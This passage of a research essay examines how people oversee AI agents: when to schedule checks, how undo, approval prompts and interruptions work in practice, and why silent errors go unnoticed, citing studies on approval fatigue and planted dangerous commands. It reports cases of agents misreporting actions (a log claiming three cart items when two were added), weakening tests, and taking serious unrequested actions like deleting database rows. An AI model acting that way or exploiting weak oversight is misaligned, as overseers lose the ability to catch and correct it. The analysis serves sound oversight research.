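The manager's answers may also get worse as the agent asks more questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second can be less safe, because its routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. This result comes from a model, not from observing reviewers, but if it is right, *h* depends on how often the agent asks. An unnecessary question would then take fifteen seconds of the manager's time and also make the manager worse at answering the next one.

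### Placing checks in a long task

Horvitz's rule deals with one action at a time. But when an agent carries out sixty steps in a row, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A manager who checks only at the end may have to throw most of the work away, and checking every step would save the manager little effort over doing the job alone.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, including travel booking, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Some of the software let users take over at any time, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look. One said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

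Most participants handled errors by following what the researchers call the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo cycle. The person checks whether the current result looks right. If it doesn't, they diagnose the problem by going back through the steps, usually from the beginning, to find the first wrong one. They then tell the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redoes everything from there.

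Zhou and colleagues turn this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = time to confirm *j*
+ P(no error from *i* + 1 to *j*) × best *T* from *j*
+ the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error is at *m*) × (time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + best *T* from *m* − 1)

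The person always spends time on the confirmation. If there is no error, the task continues from *j*. If there is one, the person also spends time on the repair, and only the steps before the error count as verified, so the schedule resumes from *m* − 1. "Best *T*" means the time under the best choice of the next check. The formula is therefore a recurrence, since its value at one step depends on its values at others.

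Trying every possible schedule would take too long for a long task, so the researchers use dynamic programming, which solves the small problems first and reuses the answers. The algorithm starts at the check that always follows the last step and works backwards. For each step, it records where the next check should go if everything up to that step has been verified. The agent can then look up the next check as it works. If a correction changes the rest of the plan, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

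The paper gives an example with five steps, which succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the person has verified step 1, the reported schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so a single check covers steps 4 and 5.

The value of an extra check depends heavily on where the error is. Zhou and colleagues assume in their simulations of image editing that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a twelve-step edit and the user checks only at the end. The user inspects two steps and waits for the agent to redo eleven, which takes 116 seconds. With an additional check after step 4, the same mistake takes 36 seconds to find and correct. But if the mistake is at step 11, the additional check finds nothing.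 It takes 10 seconds and saves only 12, because the user no longer has to inspect the first four steps to find the error. If there is no mistake, the check adds 10 seconds.

The experiment found a similar pattern. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that were shopping online, editing images and playing Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54%. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

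The study supports checking during a long task, but the saving is probably less than 13.54%. The simulation fixed the agents' behaviour in advance, and every paired trial behind that figure contained an error. At the per-step success rates the researchers assumed, from 87.5% to 93%, about a third of runs would contain no error, and the extra checks would only make those runs longer. Participants also chose between just two arrangements, neither of which let the agent keep working while they checked its earlier work.

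More reliable agents need fewer checks. When Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a sixteen-step task, the best schedule had checks at nearly every step when the rate was 70% or below, but only one check, at the end, when it was 99%. With the image-editing times above, a second check halfway through the 99% task would take 10 seconds and save about 8 on average. Some current models may already be that reliable at certain tasks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of sixteen maths problems, each depending on the previous answer, and it reached the right final answer in 65 of 70 chains without any checks. Clicking through shopping sites is a different skill, so this doesn't show that the experiment's agents were unrealistically bad, but not every agent will need checks as often as they did.

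Zhao and colleagues also derive a rule for spacing checks in a long chain of similar steps. They assume that the checker never makes a mistake and that a failed check sends the agent back to the previous checkpoint. If a check takes *c* times as much work as a step, and each step goes wrong with a small probability *ε*, the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(*c*/*ε*). When a check takes as much work as one step, the best interval is about ten steps at an error rate of 1% and five at 4%.

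They tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with sixteen-step arithmetic chains in which about 5% of steps went wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. With a check every four steps and a return to the last good state after a failure, 99 of another 100 did, and the work rose from 16 model calls to the equivalent of about 25. This is the best case for the second premise, because the checker was a program that could calculate the right answer and going back restored everything.

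### When an assumption fails

These calculations assume that people recognise an error once they look at it, that the agent can redo the work, and that only the user's time counts.

Zhou and colleagues' own observations cast some doubt on whether people will recognize an agent's errors. In 5 of the 40 trials in their study of commercial agents, participants failed to identify an error. Two involved hotels, where it was unclear whether a slightly more expensive room with better transport was a mistake at all. In the other three, participants saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but couldn't find where. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, likewise found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures,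 counts 152 in which nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people. In 114 of these, the output containing the error looked just like a correct one. A later section discusses why some errors are so hard to see, but their effect on the calculations is easy to work out.

Zhao and colleagues give a formula for checkers that sometimes accept wrong results. Suppose a task has sixteen steps, each with a 5% chance of going wrong. Without checks, the task has a 56% chance of ending up wrong. Now suppose a person checks every step and never rejects good work, and the agent retries any step the person rejects. If the person catches 90% of errors, the chance of a wrong result falls to 8%. If the person catches 14%, it falls only to 51%, despite sixteen interruptions.

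When people can miss errors, the schedule of checks affects whether the result is correct as well as how long it takes. The model in *When Should Users Check?* has a further weakness, because it treats every step before a successful check as correct. If the manager glances at the tidied folder and approves it, the eleven deletions count as verified, and any later search for an error starts after them. The remedy is to make each check more informative, for instance by listing what was deleted next to what remains. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse if it tires the person.

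The assumption that the agent can redo the work can fail in a milder or a more serious way. In the milder case, the agent can redo the work, but doing so takes more or less time than expected. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through a task and measured how long it took to recover with and without a given checkpoint. The first checkpoint protected about 157 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds of recovery time. Another, one step later, protected 42 seconds of work and saved no measurable time. The agent recovered by working the problem out afresh rather than repeating its earlier steps, so a step's original duration was a poor guide to the time needed to redo it. The study covered only 12 tasks of three or four steps each, with most of the work in the first step. Still, it suggests that a schedule based on original step times may include checks that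 aren't worth making.

When an action cannot be undone, as with the message about the budget, the check needs to come before it. The general lesson that a late check only means more work than an early one no longer applies. In the folder task, one check just before the message is worth more than any number afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes 60 failures in which people saw that something was wrong but had too little time to prevent the immediate consequence. In 54 of them, the agent had already begun or finished the consequential action by the time the user regained control. Waiting before an irreversible step can also be useful in itself, because more information may emerge in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

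Even if only the user's time matters, this way of counting it is questionable. Participants in the 48-person experiment spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent to work. Someone who does something else while waiting loses much less time when the agent has to redo ten steps, but more when a check interrupts them. Under the researchers' analysis, both differences call for fewer checks, so a schedule designed for someone who sits and watches will interrupt a busy person too often.

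Possible losses to other people are a reason to ask first. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when a tool-using agent should go ahead, multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by the seriousness of the consequences, then adds penalties for computation and for involving the user. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) schedules reviews by weighing their burden against a measure of how well the finished work fits what the person wanted. Either approach can account for more than time, but somebody has to decide how serious each consequence is and whose losses to include.

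That decision can change the answer. Suppose that when nobody notices a wrong deletion, the manager loses 5 minutes and the colleague who wrote the comments loses 55. With the half-minute undo and a detection rate of 60%, the manager's expected loss from a wrong deletion is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.3 minutes. An agent that counts only the manager's time should delete a file when it is 53% sure. If it also counts the colleague's time, it should wait until it is 92% sure.

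## What people do with undo, approval prompts and interruption

The calculations above describe a manager who looks at the agent's work, notices what is wrong and reverses it. The argument's third premise is that people do this in practice when correction takes little effort. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, most of them older than today's agents, on software whose results people can change. The rest comes from records of how people use the approval prompts and stop buttons in existing agents.

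### Mistakes that people can fix by hand

Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019), in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, studied the choice between rerunning software that has done a job badly and fixing the result by hand. In an online experiment, 750 people did a game-like task with a simulated crane. The researchers examined how accurate people thought the automation was and its "controllability", meaning how easily and how far a person can modify an automated result. When controllability was high, people reported the same satisfaction even if the automation was very inaccurate.

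This gives some support to the third premise. If the manager can retype a clumsy file name in two seconds, a few clumsy names among the sixty probably won't spoil the manager's opinion of the agent.

Participants in the same experiment strongly preferred manual control to automation, even though manual control was much slower and even when the manual controls were very poor. This result fits the premise less well. The steady satisfaction may come partly from people who hardly relied on the automation and so had little reason to mind that it was bad. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) conclude in the textbook chapter *Automation* that people decide whether to use automation partly by how easy it is to do the task themselves. People using an agent often can't do the task themselves. The manager could rename sixty files by hand, but someone who can't program can't take over from a coding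 agent.

*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a similar pattern among people with disabilities who used an assistive robot. Their satisfaction was highly sensitive to the robot's errors when it acted autonomously, but barely depended on its performance when they steered it themselves. They also preferred steering it, although this took more effort. The sample was small, and the paper suggests that healthy people may be happier to hand over their chores. Still, delegating to an agent looks more like the robot's autonomous mode than like steering, so agents' users may be less forgiving than the crane players.

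Fixing a result by hand also differs from undoing it. A crane player who sees the load in the wrong place moves it to the right one, without needing to restore an earlier state. The experiment is therefore better evidence for forward recovery from visible errors than for an undo button.

### How little control people ask for

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) examines whether people will accept imperfect software if they can adjust its output. The same researchers had earlier found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often go back to their own judgement, even when that judgement is worse.

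In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model could also make the predictions, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

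The second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move each forecast. Of those who could make no changes, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those who could move it by up to 5, and 68% of those who could move it by up to 2. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to people's willingness to use the model.

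This matters for agents because their undo tools vary widely in what they cover. If people respond to having some control, but hardly at all to how much they have, then a rewind function that misses every file changed by a shell command may reassure them as much as one that restores the whole project. How comfortable people feel delegating would then be a poor guide to whether they can recover from what the agent does. Dietvorst and colleagues tested small adjustments to numbers, so applying their result to agents is an extrapolation, though a developer could easily check it.

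In the third study, 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts and learned between rounds how well they had done. For the first round, the researchers randomly chose who could adjust the model's forecasts. Those who could were more satisfied with the process, and those limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those with no limit. But those who could adjust freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept the model's forecasts.

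In the second round, people chose their own method. Their forecasts were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles if they adjusted the model within the limit, 18.2 if they relied on it alone, 20.3 if they adjusted it freely, and 24.5 if they ignored it. These differences may partly reflect who chose which method, but they agree with the random comparison in the first round. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that participants often made the forecasts worse.

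So easy correction can also lead people to correct things that were right. The manager might take a true duplicate out of the bin because its name looks important. But there is good reason to expect the manager to do better than the forecasters, who had no information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people with extra information sometimes improve a forecast by changing it a lot, and the manager has extra information about what "tidy" was supposed to mean.

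The timing also differed. Participants adjusted each forecast before they learned the true answer, so they never had to discover an error and go back to repair it.

Being able to make changes doesn't always make people think better of the software either. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites research in which people who could adjust a citation recommender's settings rated the same recommendations as more relevant. But if people's only role is to correct the system, they may underrate its accuracy and trust it less. Extra controls also take mental effort, and several studies found that people then used them less, even though the controls worked. Both problems may arise when users hear from an agent only when something needs repairing.

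### Cheap recovery and careful thought

People may put less thought into avoiding mistakes that are easy to undo. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne studied this with puzzles in the late 1990s, starting from the idea that people weigh the effort of thinking ahead against the effort of trying things out. Their work with the eight-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, gave evidence that people plan more when each move takes more effort.

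O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, applied the idea to error recovery. The first of their three experiments used a puzzle in which the player slides and jumps pieces. It made undoing a move harder but left the forward moves as easy as before. They predicted that people would plan more and act less when undo was harder, so an easy undo should encourage them to try a move and see what happens.

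Whether that is bad depends on what a wrong move does. Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011), in *The influence of goal state access cost on planning*, varied how hard it was for people to see the arrangement they were trying to reach. In a task like the eight-puzzle, people planned more before a run of moves when the target was harder to see, and more during the moves when it was easier to see. Making the target easier to see seems to have delayed much of the planning rather than eliminated it. The extra planning in advance didn't make people solve the problems more efficiently.

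For someone supervising an agent, planning mostly means writing the request. A manager with a good undo may type "tidy the shared folder" without saying what counts as a duplicate, then look at the result. This is sensible for the file names, because it is easier to decide what one wants by looking at sixty new names than by trying to specify it beforehand. It is a bad way to handle the message about the budget, because the manager would find the flaw in the request only after the team had read the message.

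A vaguer request also makes the agent less likely to do what its user wants. In Horvitz's rule, an easy undo lowers *C*, the loss from a wrong action, but it may also lower *p*, the probability that the action is right. Suppose the agent's deletions would be right 95% of the time after a careful request and 80% after a casual one. The casual request then produces four times as many wrong deletions. If people notice them all and restore each in half a minute, the casual request adds 7.5 minutes of work over a hundred deletions. If they notice only 60%, each wrong deletion loses them 24.3 minutes on average, and the casual request adds about six hours. No experiment has shown that people write requests for agents in this way, but O'Hara and Payne's account suggests that they would.

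### Decisions that people can change

Undo may also make people less happy with what they have. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students learned to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints and gave one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to stick with their choice.

A few days later, the students whose choice was final had come to like their own print more, relative to the other one, than those who could still swap. The gap remained about a week later, when nobody could swap any longer. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected no difference. The main comparison included about 25 people, after the researchers excluded some participants, including the only student who asked for a swap.

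The students knew in advance whether the choice was final, so some might have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, students therefore learned this only after they had chosen. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and could take home either the one they had ranked third or the one they had ranked fourth. Fourteen of them then learned that their choice was final, and 15 minutes later they ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher than before. Another 15 learned that they could exchange their poster, and they showed no such rise. Yet of 89 other students who were told about both arrangements, 66% preferred the one that allowed an exchange.

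People's wish for an undo button is therefore weak evidence that having one will make them happier. But the experiments concerned matters of taste, such as choosing a poster, where no choice was a mistake. An agent can delete the wrong file, and a manager would use undo to restore it rather than to feel happier with a choice.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation might even count in favour of undo. They think that people find ways to like what they can't change, but keep noticing the flaws in what they can. A manager who kept looking for flaws while the deleted files could still be restored would support the argument for undo. However, the photography study offers little sign of extra attention, since students in both groups reported thinking about their prints roughly equally often.

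Gilbert and Ebert say that shops can promise refunds only because they know most dissatisfied customers will never return anything. They did not measure this, but it directly challenges the third premise, because these customers have noticed that something is wrong and the shop has agreed to reverse the sale, yet they still keep the goods. If users of agents behave the same way, an undo button will make them more willing to delegate but won't lead to many corrections.

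### Approving without reading

Prior approval is the main alternative to later correction, and there is now good evidence about how people use it. Some of the best comes from figures Anthropic published in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that an automated check would take over most approvals in the company's coding agent. The check is a classifier that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment (a later section covers which actions skip it).

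Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. Careful users would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, and Anthropic says that most are probably for safe, routine commands. The company's stronger evidence of carelessness is the contrast with plans, which users reject 39% of the time when Claude Code presents them for approval.

Plans and permission requests differ in content as well as in the attention they receive. A plan describes the job in a way that users can compare with what they wanted, and they may reject it because they prefer another approach. A permission request shows a single command, whose purpose may be obscure even to a programmer. The comparison therefore suggests that approval means more when people can judge what they are approving, but it doesn't prove that they would reject more commands if they read them carefully. In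 the shared folder, a plan to "delete eleven duplicates, then tell the team which budget is final" would be easier for the manager to judge than twelve separate prompts.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the underlying problem as approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked through enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

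To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It would have let through only 6 of the commands that the testers rejected.

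By these counts, combining the two would have stopped few more commands than the classifier alone. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

People rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which assumes that each routine request uses up some attention. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click through without reading will tend to reach their fiftieth request sooner. Some of the drop may therefore reflect who was still being tested at that point rather than fatigue.

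There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a decision to defend. The testers worked in an artificial environment instead of on their own projects, so an approval could not destroy any work they cared about. But they knew someone was watching, which might have made them more careful than usual. The 89% figure also doesn't count harmless actions that were blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. At Gusto, one of the companies using the automated check, it has blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

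Even if people on real projects catch twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly three quarters of them. In the folder example where the bin works and 60% of wrong deletions are noticed, prompts saved time only if the manager caught more than about 21% of wrong deletions at the prompt. The testers' catch rate was below that even early in a session. A manager who catches only 5% loses time on prompts even when nobody can restore the files, because each prompt saves an average of 0.15 minutes but takes 0.25 minutes to answer.

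The critics of the confirmation box were therefore largely right about it, but Anthropic has replaced it with software that also checks actions before they happen. The experiment compares two ways of preventing errors. The testers never had a chance to notice the damage afterwards and undo it, so their poor performance doesn't show that people do better with later correction.

### What a rising rate of interruption means

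Interruption is closer to later correction, because a person has to notice something and act on it unprompted. Anthropic's study of agent use appeared in February 2026, before the automated check became the default. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that roughly 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% among experienced users. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn being the work it does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions behind them.

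One reading is that experienced users have moved from approving every action to actively monitoring the agent. They know what it does well, let it do that, and step in when it goes wrong. This is the study's interpretation, and it is roughly what the third premise predicts.

The less favourable reading is that people grow complacent. They stop reading permission requests because nothing bad has happened, and then switch the requests off. On this view, the additional interruptions are mostly responses to obvious problems, such as a visibly stuck agent, and people miss subtler errors.

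The two rates have other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default setting, so some people may have switched it off because they had always wanted the agent to act more independently. Someone who approves each action can also stop a bad one by rejecting it, but once they turn on automatic approval, they can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Interruptions might therefore rise because they replace rejections, even if people are no more vigilant than before.

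The published interruption rates are per turn, so the rise from 5% for new users to 9% for experienced ones could mean either more or less intervention per action. To illustrate with invented action counts, suppose a new user's typical turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, because the experienced user hands over bigger jobs. Interrupting 5% of the short turns means stepping in once per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% of the long ones means stepping in about once per 220. The rate per action falls by more than half even though the rate per turn nearly doubles.

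The averages could also combine two groups. Perhaps the people who turn on automatic approval rarely interrupt, and most interruptions come from experienced users who still watch closely. Testing this would require following the same people over time and comparing their combined rejections and interruptions per action before and after they turned on automatic approval.

Even that would measure activity, not success. People interrupt an agent for many reasons, such as remembering something they forgot to mention, changing their minds or getting impatient. It would help to know what the agent was doing just before each interruption. If experienced users are monitoring actively, their interruptions should cluster around wrong or risky actions and often come before the harm is done. If they are complacent, they should interrupt after obvious trouble and seldom respond to serious mistakes until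 later.

The best test would adapt the planted-command experiment. With users' consent, researchers could insert harmless errors into real sessions and record how often people with different amounts of experience detect them, with and without automatic approval. Some errors should be visible on the screen and others should leave no sign, because both readings may be true of the same person. A programmer can be quick to stop an agent that is editing the wrong file and still fail to notice that it has weakened a test. The experiments on silent errors in the next section give some reason to expect this.

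Researchers would also need to record what happened next, especially the share of noticed errors that people reversed. That share bears most directly on the third premise, and rates of approval and interruption don't measure it.

### Satisfaction, effort and safety

These findings concern different outcomes, and an arrangement that improves one may not improve another, so they are not all evidence about whether oversight works in general.

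The case for easy correction is strongest for user satisfaction, but even there the findings vary with how people exercise control. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared an assistant that automated a whole task with one that guided users and let them choose which steps to automate. In a spreadsheet task, 13 of 20 participants felt less in control with the fully automatic assistant because they couldn't tell whether complex results were right. One said, "I felt helpless and couldn't understand what went wrong." An undo button would have been of limited help to someone who didn't know which change to undo. About half the participants said the guided assistant's detailed instructions helped them verify its work and reduce errors.

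The effect on effort is harder to judge. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, users who had it on submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). That is a substantial gain if the check caused it, but more productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt it. The count also leaves out the time that colleagues spend reviewing and repairing the changes. People don't always want to save effort, either. Roy and colleagues' participants chose the slower way of working when the faster one was available.

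To compare safety, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its monitoring system had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

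These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall risk of using either mode. If the system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manually approved sessions and 30 of every 1,000 sessions with the automated check, there would be about 0.6 serious cases per 1,000 manual sessions and about 0.7 per 1,000 automated ones, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The result agrees with the experiment on planted commands, but the experiment is stronger evidence because people and the classifier faced the same commands.

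None of this evidence shows how often people detect errors after the agent has acted, the figure on which the worked examples depended most. It does support a limited form of the third premise: people like being able to change an agent's work, and many of them step in while it is running. Their satisfaction doesn't show whether they reverse its harmful mistakes. In the forecasting experiments, the people with the most freedom to make corrections were among the most satisfied, but they did worse than those who weren't allowed to change the forecasts.

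## Errors that nobody notices in time

The fourth premise is that people notice an agent's errors while they can still reverse them. The folder calculations depended heavily on assumed detection rates. The evidence about actual rates is recent, comes from small studies and is mostly discouraging.

A silent error is a wrong action that produces no visible sign of failure, unlike a program crash or a spreadsheet full of error messages. Deleting the file with the colleague's comments was a silent error. The folder looked tidier afterwards, every remaining file opened normally, and the manager had no reason to look in the bin.

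### Having a record and being able to use it

Inspectability is how easily a person can find out what an agent did and whether it was right. It requires a record of the agent's actions that the person can follow, and a way to judge the result without redoing the work.

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. If the agent deletes the eleven files with an unlogged shell command, the only evidence the manager has is a folder with fewer files. If a log exists but the deletions are scattered among several hundred lines of listing and renaming, the manager probably won't find them. A short list of the deleted names solves both problems, but the manager still can't tell from it whether the files were duplicates. To find out, the manager would have to open each one and compare it with the remaining copy.

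The new file names are easier to check, since anyone can judge a name by reading it. Checking a deletion means comparing two long documents, which is the job the manager delegated. In the earlier example, a correct deletion saved two minutes. If comparing the files takes three, a manager who checks every deletion loses time by using the agent, so it is sensible to skip the check, at least for files that look unimportant. For some kinds of work, then, the detection rate is low because checking would take more time than delegating saves.

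### Reading an agent's steps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people can use the record an agent leaves. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to one section of the page. A list of actions is little help with an error like this, because it has no entry for a step the agent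 skipped.

The record can also be false. One participant asked for a pizza, and according to the log, the agent had added three items to the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

Participants found the record long and repetitive, and most wanted to do something else while the agent worked. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. Delay may therefore make an error harder to recognise, as well as using up the time available to undo it.

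The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Having agents explain themselves may therefore not solve the problem, because a sensible account of the steps can make a wrong result more convincing.

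For the last study, the researchers built an interface that shows what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. People using it found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. A developer who judged the interface by how quickly and confidently people finished their reviews would have considered it a clear success.

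### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch silent errors when they have good tools for finding them. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the third, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.

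Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. They moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them did not guarantee that the code was correct.

One task was to add up a member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

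Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. People were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The first round seems closer to ordinary use, because people who accept an agent's work rarely receive a list of the errors they missed.

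Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it survived (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first round's results barely changed average confidence. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and messages would miss this time.

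Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got. The 43 failures divide up as follows.

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

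In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did more than the compulsory checks, so few of these people were simply careless. The most common mistake was choosing a check that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior" and tested that behavior.

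The figures also bear on the third premise, that people correct errors when correction is easy. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 32 tasks (88%) in which they recognised it. That is encouraging, although they had the code open and fixing it was the point of the exercise. More defects went unfixed because nobody recognised them, which happened in 39 tasks.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that experienced users of Claude Code have become better at monitoring it.

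People were better at finding a silent defect just after a visible one. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the lower figure. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, which seems right.

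If the effect is real, improving an agent also makes people less likely to catch its remaining errors, because they see fewer failures to keep them alert. Suppose an agent makes 50 silent errors in a thousand tasks and people catch half, leaving 25. An improved version makes only 10, but people have relaxed and catch 9%, leaving about 9. The improvement is still worth having, but it reduces uncaught errors by less than a factor of three, even though it reduces total errors fivefold.

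The overall rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another. One participant also said the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. But code is unusually easy to inspect, because a reviewer can read it and can run it on a new input in seconds. The manager has no comparable way to test whether a deleted file mattered.

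### Delay and the undo window

A simple formula relates the detection rate to the length of the undo window:

detection rate = *q*(1 − e^(−*w*/*t*))

Here *q* is the share of wrong actions that anybody ever notices, *w* is the length of the undo window and *t* is the average delay before someone notices. The formula assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so an error that someone will eventually notice has the same chance of being noticed in the next hour however long it has already gone unnoticed. A fraction e^(−*w*/*t*) of such errors is then still unnoticed when the window closes.

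Some email services let users cancel a message for 30 seconds after sending it. If people take ten minutes on average to realise that a message was wrong, they can cancel only 5% of the wrong ones, even if they eventually notice them all. A backup kept for 30 days lets people undo over 99% of errors when they take five days on average to notice them, but only 39% when they take 60 days.

The table also shows what happens when people never notice some errors. Purely for illustration, it uses the result from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants recognised 45% of silent defects.

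| Undo window | Average delay | Detection rate if people eventually notice every error | Detection rate if they ever notice 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 5% | 2% |
| 30 days | 5 days | over 99% | 45% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 39% | 18% |

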